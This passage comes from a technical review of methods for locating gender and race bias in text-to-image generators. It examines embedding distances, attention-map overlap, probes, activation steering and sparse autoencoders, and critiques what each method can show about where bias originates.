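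The detector also adds uncertainty. In a check of 100 pictures, it missed the word "woman" most often, so its errors may differ by gender. As with GradCAM maps, overlap with a word's attention region shows only a correlation.

### LightFair's text and image distances

*LightFair* makes the comparison between stages with distances. Let $t$ be the text embedding of a neutral prompt such as "Photo portrait of a doctor", and let $t_m$ and $t_f$ be the embeddings of the same prompt with "male" or "female" added. Let $v$, $v_m$ and $v_f$ be the average CLIP embeddings of the pictures generated from those three prompts. With $s$ as the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity, the two measurements are

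$$D_{\text{Text}} = |s(t, t_m) - s(t, t_f)|$$

$$D_{\text{Image}} = |s(v, v_m) - s(v, v_f)|$$

A third measurement, $D_{\text{Text-Image}}$, replaces $t_m$ and $t_f$ in the first formula with $v_m$ and $v_f$. It measures whether the neutral prompt is closer to the pictures of men or of women.

The researchers calculated this third measurement for 80 occupations and generated 500 images for each. Occupations with a larger difference in distance tended to have a stronger gender imbalance in their images. This is evidence that embeddings can help predict what a generator draws. But the measurement also depends on the image stage, because it uses pictures that the generator has already made. If the generator draws male doctors with more medical equipment than female ones, the prompt for "doctor" may lie nearer to the male pictures because of the equipment.

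LightFair compared the two stages directly for only six occupations. It found that $D_{\text{Image}}$ was larger than $D_{\text{Text}}$ and concluded that the denoiser amplifies the text encoder's bias. Its text measurement improves on δ and α because it uses the generator's own encoder. Its image measurement still depends on CLIP's image encoder, and both measurements discard the direction of the bias.

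LightFair also adjusted the text encoder until the neutral prompt was about equally distant from $v_m$ and $v_f$, and used the adjusted encoder for all but the first quarter of the denoising steps. The average difference between the shares of men and women fell from 0.73 to 0.30 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.85 to 0.33 in version 2.1. A difference of 0.30 corresponds to a split of 65% to 35%.

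This shows that changing the text embedding is enough to change who appears in the pictures, but not that the original embedding caused the imbalance. The adjusted embedding may be compensating for a bias in the denoiser. Mandal and colleagues propose the reverse, giving the denoiser a female bias to offset a male bias in the text encoder.

LightFair gives a mathematical reason for equalising the distances. If $d_i$ is the distance from the neutral prompt to group $i$, the proof assumes that the generator draws that group with probability

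$$P(i) = \frac{e^{-d_i^2/2\rho^2}}{\sum_k e^{-d_k^2/2\rho^2}}$$

where $\rho$ sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. Equal distances then give equal shares. But this formula already assumes that distance in CLIP's space determines whom the generator draws, which is the relationship in question. The proof also assumes that gender and occupation are independent. The researchers defend this on the ground that they generate equally many training pictures for each gender, but that describes their training pictures, not what the generator does with a neutral prompt. The remaining split of 65% to 35% means either that the training didn't fully equalise the distances or that equal distances don't guarantee equal shares.

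### Cosine differences have no common unit

All of these comparisons assume that a difference of, say, 0.05 between cosine similarities means the same thing in text embeddings as in image embeddings. That assumption may not hold, because a model may separate pictures of men and women much more sharply than the corresponding words. Scores from different stages therefore lack a common scale, just as scores from different models do.

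Suppose a neutral prompt has a distance of 0.05 to its male version and 0.08 to its female version, so $D_{\text{Text}}$ is 0.03. For the pictures, the distances are 0.10 and 0.25, so $D_{\text{Image}}$ is 0.15, five times as large. If the male and female prompts are 0.10 apart and the male and female pictures are 0.50 apart, both $D_{\text{Text}}$ and $D_{\text{Image}}$ are 30% of the male-female distance at their stage, so there is no amplification relative to that distance.

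In the web-caption results of *Revealing Gender Bias from Prompt to Image in Stable Diffusion*, the change in bias from text embeddings to latents depends on the unit. The gap between the masculine and feminine similarities rose from 0.022 to 0.028 in version 1.4 and from 0.002 to 0.023 in version 2.0. But version 2.0's text embeddings were much closer together to begin with. Dividing each gap by the distance between the neutral and feminine versions gives 24% for the text and 12% for the latents in version 1.4, and about 10% for both in version 2.0. Because of rounding, the text figure for version 2.0 could be anywhere from about 5% to 15%.

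Rescaling doesn't solve everything, because the text score and the image score also describe different kinds of thing. Imagine that all pictures of men have one embedding, all pictures of women have another, and the two have a cosine similarity of $c$. If a share $p$ of the pictures shows men, the image–image score is

$$II = p(1-c) - (1-p)(1-c) = (2p-1)(1-c)$$

The score therefore depends on both the share of men and how distinct the generator makes the two genders look. If 90% of the doctors are men, the score is 0.08 when $c$ is 0.9 and 0.16 when $c$ is 0.8, so the scores of two generators with the same gender ratio could differ by a factor of two. This is another reason to be cautious about the comparison between DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2, since each generator produced its own reference pictures of men and women.

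A text embedding, by contrast, has no proportion of men to measure, because the neutral prompt produces the same vector whether the generator then draws a man or a woman. The embedding's score measures how that single vector leans toward men or women, and the denoiser may turn the same lean into a 55% majority or a 95% one. Subtracting this score from the image score, as δ does, therefore doesn't isolate the bias the denoiser added.

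### Why the shares of blame don't add up

Researchers could avoid the problem of units by measuring each component's effect on the finished pictures. They would replace one component with an unbiased version and see how much the share of men changes. Every effect would then be in percentage points, but dividing the total among the components can still be ambiguous.

Suppose a generator produces these shares of men for "a photo of a doctor":

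| Text encoder | Denoiser | Men among the doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Unbiased | 50% |
| Biased | Unbiased | 60% |
| Unbiased | Biased | 60% |
| Biased | Biased | 90% |

The two biases together add 40 points to the share of men. If the researchers start with the complete system and replace the encoder first, the share falls from 90% to 60%, so the encoder seems responsible for 30 points. Replacing the denoiser next removes the last 10. If they replace the denoiser first, the denoiser accounts for 30 points and the encoder for 10. Both sets of measurements are correct, because the encoder's effect depends on whether the denoiser is still biased when the encoder is replaced.

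Each bias adds 10 points by itself, but the other 20 appear only when both are present, so they can't be attributed to either component alone. Friedrich and colleagues warned about this kind of interaction.

Using a different scale, such as odds, sometimes removes the ambiguity. At 60% men, the odds of a man are 1.5 to 1. If each component multiplied the odds by 1.5, the two together would give 2.25 to 1, or 69% men, and each component would have the same effect in either order. But the 90% in this example corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, so the components interact on the odds scale too.

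Averaging over both orders gives the encoder (30 + 10)/2 = 20 points and the denoiser the same. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. The components' values always add up to the total, and components with identical effects get equal values, so it is a reasonable way to report a single figure for each part. But it doesn't predict the effect of a repair. Fixing only the encoder would remove 30 points, not 20, while adding the biased encoder to an otherwise fair system would introduce only 10. For practical decisions, the four percentages in the table are more useful than the average.

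The work also grows quickly with the number of components. A four-part system such as Lens has 16 combinations of biased and unbiased parts and 24 orders in which to replace them. Each combination would need hundreds of pictures for every prompt.

It is also unclear what an unbiased encoder would be. Researchers can't use just any other encoder, because a denoiser works only with the kind of embeddings it was trained on. An encoder adjusted as in *LightFair* is compatible, but because it is trained towards balanced pictures, it can hide the denoiser's bias by compensating for it. If the adjustment worked perfectly, the third row of the table would show 50% men instead of 60%. Replacing the encoder first would then remove all 40 points, and the denoiser would appear to have no bias.

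## Locating bias inside the denoising network

Replacing the whole denoiser could show how much it contributes to a bias, but not which of its layers are involved. Researchers have therefore started to measure bias in individual layers and at individual time steps. Most of these experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old model, though a few include newer generators.

The denoiser in Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a U-Net. Its first blocks shrink the latent, a bottleneck block works on the smallest version, and the remaining blocks enlarge it again. Most blocks contain both cross-attention layers, which receive the prompt, and self-attention layers, which relate image positions only to one another.

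### Overlap between attention maps

A cross-attention map shows which parts of a picture respond to a given word. Chakraborty, Faklaris and colleagues (2025), in *BIASMAP*, use these maps to test whether a generator links occupations to gender or race. For gender, their method has five steps:

1. Generate a picture from a neutral prompt such as "A photo of the face of a nurse". Record the vectors $Q$ that each cross-attention layer computes for the image positions.
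2. Pass a second prompt, "A photo of the face of a nurse and gender", through the text encoder. This prompt plays no part in drawing the picture. Each cross-attention layer turns its words into vectors $K'$.
3. Calculate how strongly each image position would respond to each word: $$A = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK'^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$ Here $d$ is the length of the vectors, and softmax turns the values for each position into shares that add up to 1.
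4. Add up the maps for each word over all blocks, attention heads and time steps. Keep the 30% of positions with the highest values, which gives a mask $\bar{M}$ of ones and zeros.
5. Divide the number of positions that are in both masks by the number that are in at least one: $$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{x,y} \bar{M}_a[x,y]\,\bar{M}_b[x,y]}{\sum_{x,y} \max(\bar{M}_a[x,y],\,\bar{M}_b[x,y])}$$

Suppose a picture has 100 positions, so each mask covers 30. If the masks share 15 positions, they cover 45 in total, and the overlap is 15/45 = 0.33. Two masks placed at random would share about nine positions, giving an overlap of 9/51 = 0.18.

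Chakraborty and colleagues generated 100 pictures for each of 20 occupations. The average overlap was 0.363 for gender and 0.414 for race. They also built a correction that moves the latent at every step in the direction that reduces the overlap. The table compares this correction with Fair Diffusion, an earlier method that alternates the gender or race in the instructions to the generator. Imbalance is the difference between two groups' shares of the pictures, so 0 means equal shares.

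| Version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Gender imbalance | Gender overlap | Race imbalance | Race overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.59 | 0.363 | 0.82 | 0.414 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.14 | 0.393 | 0.32 | 0.438 |
| BiasMap's correction | 0.48 | 0.215 | 0.38 | 0.250 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0.189 | 0.25 | 0.240 |

Fair Diffusion made the output much more balanced but slightly increased the overlap. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that a generator can produce balanced pictures and still be biased internally. Another explanation is that overlap doesn't measure bias. The prompt asks for a nurse's face, and the face is also where gender is most visible. Both words can correspond to the same part of the picture because they describe the same person, even if the generator draws equal numbers of male and female nurses.

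The paper's own results support this explanation. For journalists, the overlap with gender was 0.434, although the gender split was almost even (an imbalance of 0.02). For mechanics, the imbalance was 0.88, but the overlap was only 0.175, about the level expected by chance. Across all 20 occupations, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.3 between overlap and imbalance, so occupations with more overlap were, if anything, slightly more balanced.

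Chakraborty and colleagues tested the score by comparing the map for "race" with the maps for eight other words. "Ethnicity", the closest to "race" in CLIP's text embeddings, had the largest overlap at 0.40, while "language" had 0.25. But the cross-attention layers compute their maps from those same text embeddings, so similar words should produce similar maps whatever the picture shows. "Race" also overlapped slightly more with the average occupation (0.414) than with "ethnicity", which would be strange if overlap measured how closely a generator links two concepts.

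The score also doesn't give the direction of a bias. A large overlap between "nurse" and "gender" doesn't show which gender the generator is biased toward. Comparing "nurse" with "woman" and then with "man" might show this. Comparing it with an unrelated word for the same region, such as "eyes", would show how much of the overlap comes from location alone.

The correction is an intervention, so it provides better evidence than the maps, but the results are mixed. It reduced the gender overlap by 41% and the gender imbalance by only 19%. Racial imbalance fell by more than half, but the correction alters the latent at every step, so this may be due to other changes in the pictures. Chakraborty and colleagues say their method can't guarantee balanced output, which they think depends mostly on CLIP.

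### Comparing features between prompts

Researchers usually measure who appears in generated pictures with a separate classifier, which can fail badly. *Probing intrinsic bias* (2026) reports that FairFace, a common classifier of apparent race, gender and age, did not detect 69% of the Native American faces that SDXL generated, and misclassified many of the others. FairFace could not have labelled any of them correctly because it has no Native American label. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) lists its race labels as Black, East Asian, Indian, Latinx, Middle Eastern, Southeast Asian and White.

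Such errors can remove a group from an audit altogether. If 20 of 100 generated faces are Native American and the classifier misses 69% of them, about 14 are not counted. If it also labels the other six as members of other groups, the audit would report 86 faces, none of them Native American.

To avoid this problem, the study compares features inside the generator. It takes the features that a neutral prompt produces at a given layer and time step, and measures how similar they are to the features that prompts naming an attribute produce. With cosine similarity, a comparison of this kind would be

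$$\text{similarity}_{l,t}(a) = \cos\big(H_{l,t}(p),\, H_{l,t}(p_a)\big)$$

where $H_{l,t}$ stands for the features at layer $l$ and time step $t$, $p$ for a neutral prompt such as "a photo of a doctor", and $p_a$ for the same prompt with attribute $a$ added. If the neutral features are consistently closer to those for "a white doctor" than to those for "a Native American doctor", the generator probably draws white doctors by default. The comparison needs no classifier, so it can include groups for which no reliable classifier exists.

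In SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5, trends in similarity at specific layers and time steps correlated with the results of external classifiers for well-defined categories. This is encouraging, but it tests the method on categories that classifiers can already identify. For Native American faces, the case that motivated the study, a correlation with FairFace would mean little. An independent check would require people to label the pictures.

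SDXL has 70 self-attention layers, so with 50 time steps a researcher could choose among 3,500 combinations of layer and step. Bias scores from some of these combinations would correlate with a classifier's results by chance. A convincing test would choose the layer and step using some attributes and then measure the correlation on others.

The attribute prompt may also change more than the attribute. If the words "Native American" make the generator add traditional dress, the features will differ from those of an ordinary doctor partly because of the clothes. The neutral prompt would then look further from that group than it is. *SCALEX*, which found gender bias in occupation prompts, has a similar weakness because it compares directions in the U-Net's bottleneck that it derives from written prompts alone. Both methods assume that a word such as "woman" affects the features in the same way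 as when the generator draws a woman without the prompt specifying one.

### Probing the generator's own choices

Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, avoid that assumption by studying pictures in which the prompt left the choice open. Their method sorts the pictures after the generator has drawn them:

1. Generate pictures from neutral prompts such as "a photo of a person".
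2. Record the activations after each attention layer at each time step, and average them over all image positions.
3. Label the finished pictures with a classifier based on CLIP, for example as men or women.
4. For each layer and time step, train a linear probe to predict the label from the activations.
5. Rank the layers by the accuracy of their probes.

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, probes predicted gender best near the bottleneck and were generally more accurate after self-attention than after cross-attention. Zaleska and colleagues suggest that self-attention combines separate random cues into a consistent person. For example, if the noise happens to contain a hint of long hair in one place and lipstick in another, self-attention can relate the two positions so that the model generates a woman.

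The method needs enough images of each group. Stable Diffusion generates so few images of old people that Zaleska and colleagues had to add prompts such as "a person with gray hair" to study age. The method also depends on the classifier that provides the labels, so it would handle Native American faces no better than an output audit with the same classifier.

Averaging over positions discards information about where things are. Zaleska and colleagues did this mainly to save memory, since the full activations of a single layer for 3,000 pictures would take about 183 gigabytes instead of 0.2. Sampling ten random positions from each picture instead gave slightly worse results when they used the probes to change the generator's output.

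### Why prompts with gender words point to cross-attention

Earlier researchers usually located concepts by prompt injection. They gave one cross-attention layer a specific prompt, such as "a photo of a woman", and gave all the other layers a neutral one. If the generated image showed a woman, they concluded that this layer controlled gender.

Prompt injection can't test self-attention layers, because they receive no prompt. It also measures the response to a gender word, which enters the denoiser through cross-attention. The prompt "a photo of a person" contains no gender word, so something else must determine whether the generated image shows a man or a woman. Prompt injection therefore measures something different from what the probes measure.

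Zaleska and colleagues tested whether the network's internal state differs between pictures whose prompt specifies a person's gender or age and pictures whose prompt doesn't. They trained probes to distinguish men drawn from "a photo of a person" from men drawn from "a photo of a man". The probes identified the prompt correctly for 62% of new pictures, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 71% of the time for women and 89% for younger people. The researchers conclude that the generator uses different mechanisms for attributes the prompt leaves open and for explicit instructions.

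That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Any change in wording alters the activations, so a probe might also distinguish "a photo of a person" from "a picture of somebody", although neither mentions gender. Zaleska and colleagues would need that comparison as a control.

### Steering the generator

The probes also provide a way to intervene. As in TCAV, each probe supplies a direction $\hat{w}$ from one group towards the other. Zaleska and colleagues scale this vector to length 1 and add a multiple of it to the layer's activations:

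$$H' = H + \alpha\,\frac{\hat{w}}{\|\hat{w}\|}$$

The strength $\alpha$ sets how far the activations move, and its sign sets the direction. For gender, the researchers used strengths of 10 and −10 at four self-attention layers in and just after the bottleneck. They began moving the activations after the first 15 time steps, because the probes were inaccurate before then. For each batch of pictures, they chose between men and women at random with equal probability.

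They measured the result with fairness discrepancy, an output metric that *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* credits to *Balancing Act* (2024). It is the distance between the groups' actual shares $p$ and their target shares $\bar{p}$:

$$\text{FD} = \|\bar{p} - p\|_2$$

If 90% of the pictures show men and the target is 50%, the shares of men and women are each off by 0.4, and the score is $\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.4^2}$ = 0.57. The maximum score is 0.71 for two groups, 0.82 for three and 0.87 for four, so scores for gender, age and race aren't directly comparable. With 500 pictures, even a perfectly fair generator would score about 0.025 for gender on average. The score also depends on the classifier used to label the pictures. Zaleska and colleagues used FairFace, while *Balancing Act* used CLIP.

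Steering reduced the gender score from 0.564 to 0.087. For a single prompt, that would correspond to a change from a 90:10 split to 56:44. Steering also reduced the age score from 0.752 to 0.133 and the race score from 0.558 to 0.266, with little effect on image quality.

The figure of 0.087 seems to come from probes trained on prompts that named a gender, because the same row of results appears under that description in another comparison. Probes trained on neutral prompts gave almost the same score, 0.089, so directions learned from either kind of prompt worked about equally well. This doesn't fit well with the claim that the generator uses different mechanisms for its own choices and for explicit instructions.

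Zaleska and colleagues also compared self-attention and cross-attention layers. They steered after each kind of layer in the same blocks, and separately fine-tuned each kind. For fine-tuning, they generated pictures from prompts such as "a face of a young doctor", relabelled them "a face of a doctor" and trained the layers on these pairs. The table shows fairness discrepancy, where lower is better.

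| Method | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Steering after cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
| Steering after self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |
| Fine-tuning cross-attention | 0.535 | 0.681 | 0.449 |
| Fine-tuning self-attention | 0.463 | 0.770 | 0.524 |

Steering worked much better when applied after self-attention, especially for gender. Scale could explain part of the difference, because a steering vector of the same length has less effect in a layer with larger activations. Zaleska and colleagues chose the steering strength separately for each task, so the scores measure what steering can achieve after tuning.

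Fine-tuning had much less effect, and self-attention was the better choice only for gender. Fine-tuning self-attention for age slightly increased the score. This may be because fine-tuning changes how the generator links captions to pictures, and captions enter the denoiser through cross-attention. Self-attention may therefore be the best place to steer a finished generator but not the best place to retrain it.

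### Newer and larger generators

Zaleska and colleagues gave SDXL the prompt "a photo of the USA president", which usually produced Donald Trump, Barack Obama or Joe Biden. They then steered 100 pictures towards Obama. This succeeded in 83% of cases when they steered the 20 self-attention layers with the best probes, compared with 51% for 20 random layers and 91% for all 70. The pictures changed most when they steered every layer and least when they steered random ones.

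Some layers are more effective than others, but random layers still succeeded about half the time, so the choice may not take place only in the best 20. If gender and race are similarly spread across layers, an auditor who examined only a few could miss much of the signal.

SANA, a newer generator, uses a 20-block transformer instead of a U-Net, and its text encoder is a language model. Steering its six best self-attention layers changed the apparent gender with less effect on the background than steering all of them. The evidence consists of example pictures, so it doesn't show how much the gender balance improved.

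The supplement to *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* reports that steering ten selected layers of FLUX raised the share of women from 61% to 98%, or the share of men from 39% to 95%. The probing method therefore works on this newer design. However, FLUX processes text and image positions together in its attention layers, so it has no separate cross-attention layers to compare with self-attention, and the main finding from Stable Diffusion 1.5 has no direct counterpart.

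### Sparse autoencoders

Probes find a direction that separates men from women, but that direction may combine hair, clothing and facial features. Single units are no easier to interpret, because many respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that is meant to separate these responses by rewriting a layer's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

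Suppose a layer has two units. Beards produce the activations (3, 0), glasses produce (0, 3) and hats produce (3, 3). The first unit responds to both beards and hats, so silencing it would affect both. A sparse autoencoder could learn one feature for each pattern and represent (3, 3) as "hat" alone. Researchers could then reduce the "beard" feature without changing hats. But someone with a beard and glasses might also produce (3, 3), and the autoencoder would wrongly represent them as wearing a hat. The features it learns are therefore an interpretation of the activations, which may be wrong.

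Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a version that keeps only the $k$ largest features. It turns the activations $h$ into features $s$ and then reconstructs the activations as $\hat{h}$:

$$s = \operatorname{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b)\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,s + b$$

Training adjusts the weights $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the offset $b$ to minimise the reconstruction error $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$. It doesn't specify which features the autoencoder should learn, so the researchers still have to find those related to gender.

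### Ranking features with DiffLens

Shi and colleagues call their method DiffLens. They apply it to the bottleneck of the U-Net in four steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the bottleneck's activations.
2. Train a small classifier $F$ to estimate an attribute, such as the probability of "male", from the features.
3. Calculate how much each feature $s_i$ contributes to this estimate as the features change from a baseline $s'$ to their actual values: $$S(s_i) = (s_i - s_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(s' + u(s - s')\big)}{\partial s_i}\,du$$
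4. Add up the scores over many generated pictures and select the highest-ranked features. During generation, multiply these features by a constant or add a constant to them.

For example, suppose the feature for a moustache rises from 0 to 2 and each unit raises the estimated probability of "male" by 0.1. Its score is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. A feature for short hair that rises by 1 and has the same effect per unit scores 0.1. The score requires an integral because the effect per unit usually varies as the features change.

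The ranking measures how much a feature influences the classifier, not the picture. A feature could help the classifier recognise men even if the denoiser did not use it. The last step is essential because it tests whether changing the selected features changes who appears in the picture.

In Stable Diffusion, scaling these features reduced fairness discrepancy from 0.564 to 0.046 for gender and from 0.752 to 0.049 for age, averaged over four occupations. Both scores are better than those from steering with probes. For race, the score fell only from 0.558 to 0.401, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that some racial features are hard to identify precisely.

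They also tested DiffLens on P2, a prompt-free generator trained on celebrity faces. The table shows how each part of the method affected P2's gender balance and image quality. Lower scores are better on both measures.

| Features or units changed in P2 | Fairness discrepancy | Image quality (FID) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.226 | 33.38 |
| Most active original units | 0.190 | 34.27 |
| Most active sparse features | 0.303 | 32.70 |
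| Original units ranked by influence | 0.072 | 41.68 |
| Sparse features ranked by influence (DiffLens) | 0.002 | 31.93 |

Choosing the most active features made the imbalance worse, which is further evidence that strong activation is a poor guide to bias. Ranking features by influence greatly reduced the imbalance even without the autoencoder, but it lowered image quality. Adding the autoencoder prevented that loss of quality and brought the score close to zero.

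### What sparse features represent

Shi and colleagues inspected the selected features by hand. Some represented short hair or moustaches, and others represented poses, such as turning sideways or lowering the head. The sideways pose was associated with both gender and age because it often appeared in pictures of older men. Reducing that feature to change one attribute could therefore affect the other.

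The selected features are visible traits that the classifier associates with men or women, and this result makes it misleading to call them the generator's representation of gender. Changing enough of them changes the person's apparent gender, but it may also make the remaining men or women look more stereotypical. Fairness discrepancy would not measure this, because it only counts the pictures in each group.

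Sparse autoencoders can also work on the text encoder. In *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one on CLIP's activations for 257,478 short biographies. For each occupation, their method, SAE Debias, averages the features of men's biographies and subtracts the average for women's. It then removes a small multiple of this difference from the activations of the job title in the prompt.

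The effect on neutral prompts was small. Across 83 occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the majority gender's average share fell from 85.18% to 83.49%. With only ten images per occupation, even a balanced generator would average about 62%, because an exact five-to-five split is uncommon. The reduction in SDXL was larger, at more than 6%, but a standard measure of image quality fell from 13.79 to 10.25. SDXL also began to generate the wrong gender for some prompts that specified one.

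The text encoder may still contribute substantially to the bias. SAE Debias makes only a small change, and the difference between men's and women's biographies may not be what makes Stable Diffusion draw a man for "doctor". LightFair's adjustment of the text encoder changed the output of the same generator family much more.

### Where and when gender is settled

The methods give conflicting results about which part of the U-Net matters most. In BiasMap's analysis of five occupations, the overlap between occupation and gender was 0.42 to 0.48 in the first high-resolution block but only 0.15 to 0.19 at the bottleneck, where chance would give about 0.18. It rose again in the last blocks. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the high-resolution blocks encode most of the association. Probes, by contrast, detect gender most accurately near the bottleneck, and DiffLens was able to change it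 there.

These findings are compatible because the methods measure different things. The activations at the bottleneck may represent gender clearly even if the words "nurse" and "gender" attract attention to different positions. If so, low overlap is no reason to ignore a layer. But Shi and colleagues restricted their comparison to the bottleneck, so DiffLens doesn't show that this layer is the best place to intervene.

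The evidence about timing is more consistent. *Critical windows* (2024) generated 200 portraits of laboratory technicians with Stable Diffusion 2.1, added noise to them and denoised them again. The new portrait kept the original's apparent gender more than 80% of the time after 80 of 100 noise steps, but only about half the time after 84. Denoising runs in the opposite direction, so gender normally becomes stable roughly 16% to 20% of the way through.

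This fits both the probes' poor performance in the first 15 steps and the earlier experiments in which Kim and colleagues changed the gender of people in the images by using a different prompt for the first part of denoising. But a probe only shows when information becomes easy to read. With a sampler that adds no noise during denoising, the prompt and the starting noise together determine the whole picture, including gender, before the first step, even if no linear probe can detect it yet.

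A "stable" gender can still change. Zaleska and colleagues began steering after step 15 and changed the gender in enough pictures to bring the split close to even. Their intervention was much stronger than the ordinary variation the denoiser handles, so it could alter gender where it would otherwise have stayed the same.

### Why successful steering doesn't reveal the origin of a bias

Zaleska and colleagues argue that when a prompt contains no gender word, cross-attention doesn't indicate gender, so the choice must come from the starting noise. That may explain why one picture shows a man and another a woman, but it can't explain why most pictures of doctors show men. The starting noise follows the same distribution for every prompt, yet Stable Diffusion generates mostly men for pilots and almost only women for nurses. The difference must come from the prompt, even though neither word specifies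 a gender.

A simple model shows how a probe can miss this. Suppose the starting noise contributes a random value $n$ to the choice, which a self-attention layer carries, and the word "doctor" contributes a fixed value $b$ through cross-attention. The generator draws a man whenever

$$n + b > 0$$

Suppose a model generates pictures of doctors, and a doctor is a man whenever $n + b$ is above zero, where $n$ comes from a self-attention layer and $b$ from a cross-attention layer. If $n$ follows a standard normal distribution and $b$ is always 1.28, 90% of the doctors are men. A probe on the self-attention layer can predict the gender in every picture by checking whether $n$ is above −1.28. Because $b$ is the same in every picture, a probe on the cross-attention layer can't distinguish men from women. Yet the bias comes entirely from $b$, since half of the doctors would be women without it.

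Steering would succeed in this model too. Adding 5 or −5 to $n$ at random, with equal probability, would make almost exactly half of the doctors men, because the researchers' random choice would determine each doctor's gender as long as the push was strong enough to outweigh everything else. The intervention would show that changing the self-attention layer is enough to control gender, but not where the bias came from.

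Interventions at several points in a real generator can change its bias. In *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions*, Park, Lee and Chung (2025) choose an attribute at random with equal probability and introduce it through selected cross-attention layers. Their method balanced race while preserving details such as the background. Other researchers have changed the gender ratio through the text embedding, the bottleneck and the guidance step. These interventions act at different places, so they can't all identify a single origin of the bias.

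Some of the bias may not involve a prompt. P2, which has no text encoder, generates about three images of men for every seven of women. In a text-to-image system, such a skew could add to whatever bias the prompt contributes, or interact with it.

To look for the origin of the bias, researchers could generate pictures from one neutral prompt, "a photo of a doctor", but copy in the activations of one layer from a run with another, "a photo of a person", and the same starting noise. If the share of men moved towards the share for "person", that layer would carry some of the difference that the word "doctor" makes. This test would not add a gender word, as prompt injection with "man" or "woman" does, or impose a balance from outside, as random steering does. Researchers would still have to test layers both separately and together, because their effects may interact.

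## Generators built around a language model

Many newer generators use a large language model where Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses CLIP, and in some the language model also produces the image. Researchers therefore have to divide these systems into different stages before they can ask where bias enters.

In a unified model such as VILA-U, a single language model both answers questions about pictures and draws new ones. It can do this because an image tokeniser represents each picture as a sequence of tokens, which are codes from a fixed list. The tokeniser's encoder turns pictures into tokens, and its decoder turns tokens back into pictures. To draw, the language model reads the prompt $x$ and chooses one image token $z_t$ after another, as it would choose words, with probability

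$$P(z_t \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

Other generators keep a separate denoiser and use the language model to process the prompt. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) describes four of them. SANA uses the language model Gemma-2, FLUX.2 uses Mistral Small, and Qwen-Image and OmniGen2 use Qwen2.5-VL, which also accepts images as input. In all four, the language model's activations guide the denoiser. FLUX.2 can also rewrite the prompt first, as Lens does.

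### Tracing bias in VILA-U

*On Fairness of Unified Multimodal Large Language Model for Image Generation* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares six unified models with Stable Diffusion. Each unified model generated 160 images for each of 50 occupations, and a classifier labelled gender and race. The bias score is the average difference between the shares of each pair of groups, so a split of 95% men and 5% women scores 0.90.

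| Model | Gender | Race | Gender and race combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Emu3 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| TokenFlow | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Show-o | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Janus | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| VILA-U | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Janus-Pro | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Highest possible score | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The last row follows from the formula. Four racial groups form six pairs, and if every picture shows the same group, only three of those pairs differ, so the worst possible race score is 0.5. A race score of 0.48 is therefore nearly the worst possible, even though it is much lower than the gender scores. All these models are now old.

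Liu and colleagues then looked for the source of the bias in VILA-U. They passed a balanced set of face photographs through the tokeniser's encoder and trained a linear probe to predict gender from the resulting embeddings. They report only that the probe's accuracy was high. They reasoned that the decoder should preserve gender too, since it learns to reverse the encoder, and concluded that the tokeniser was unlikely to be the source.

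High accuracy shows that the encoder keeps information about gender, but the encoder could still treat men and women differently. VILA-U also does not use the encoder when it generates an image from a prompt, because the language model supplies the tokens. A more direct test would be to encode and decode photographs of equal numbers of men and women, then count how many people changed apparent gender. If one woman in ten came out as a man and no man changed, the set would go from 50% to 55% men, a bias far too small to explain a 95:5 split. Liu and colleagues have some evidence about the decoder, since prompts such as "Asian professor" nearly always produced pictures with the requested attribute.

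Their case against the language model rests on a comparison of image tokens. They generated pictures from a neutral prompt, such as "a photo of a professor", and from versions that named a group, such as "a photo of a female professor". They then compared the token distributions $P$ and $Q$ of two prompts by the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$D_{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

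Here $D_{KL}$ measures how much one distribution differs from another. With logarithms to base 2, $D_{JS}$ is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Suppose one token appears only in pictures of men and another only in pictures of women, and the neutral prompt produces the "male" token 90% of the time and the "female" token the other 10%. The neutral prompt's $D_{JS}$ is then 0.05 from the male prompt and 0.76 from the female one.

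In VILA-U, the neutral prompt's tokens were closest to those of the group that dominated the images the model generated. Liu and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mainly from the language model.

It isn't clear how the paper counts tokens. Its formula counts whole sequences, but a picture consists of so many tokens that two samples would almost never be identical. $P$ and $Q$ would then not overlap, and the divergence would be 1 for every pair of prompts. The accompanying text describes a distribution over individual tokens, which would work, so the paper probably uses that. It gives neither the number of samples nor the divergences.

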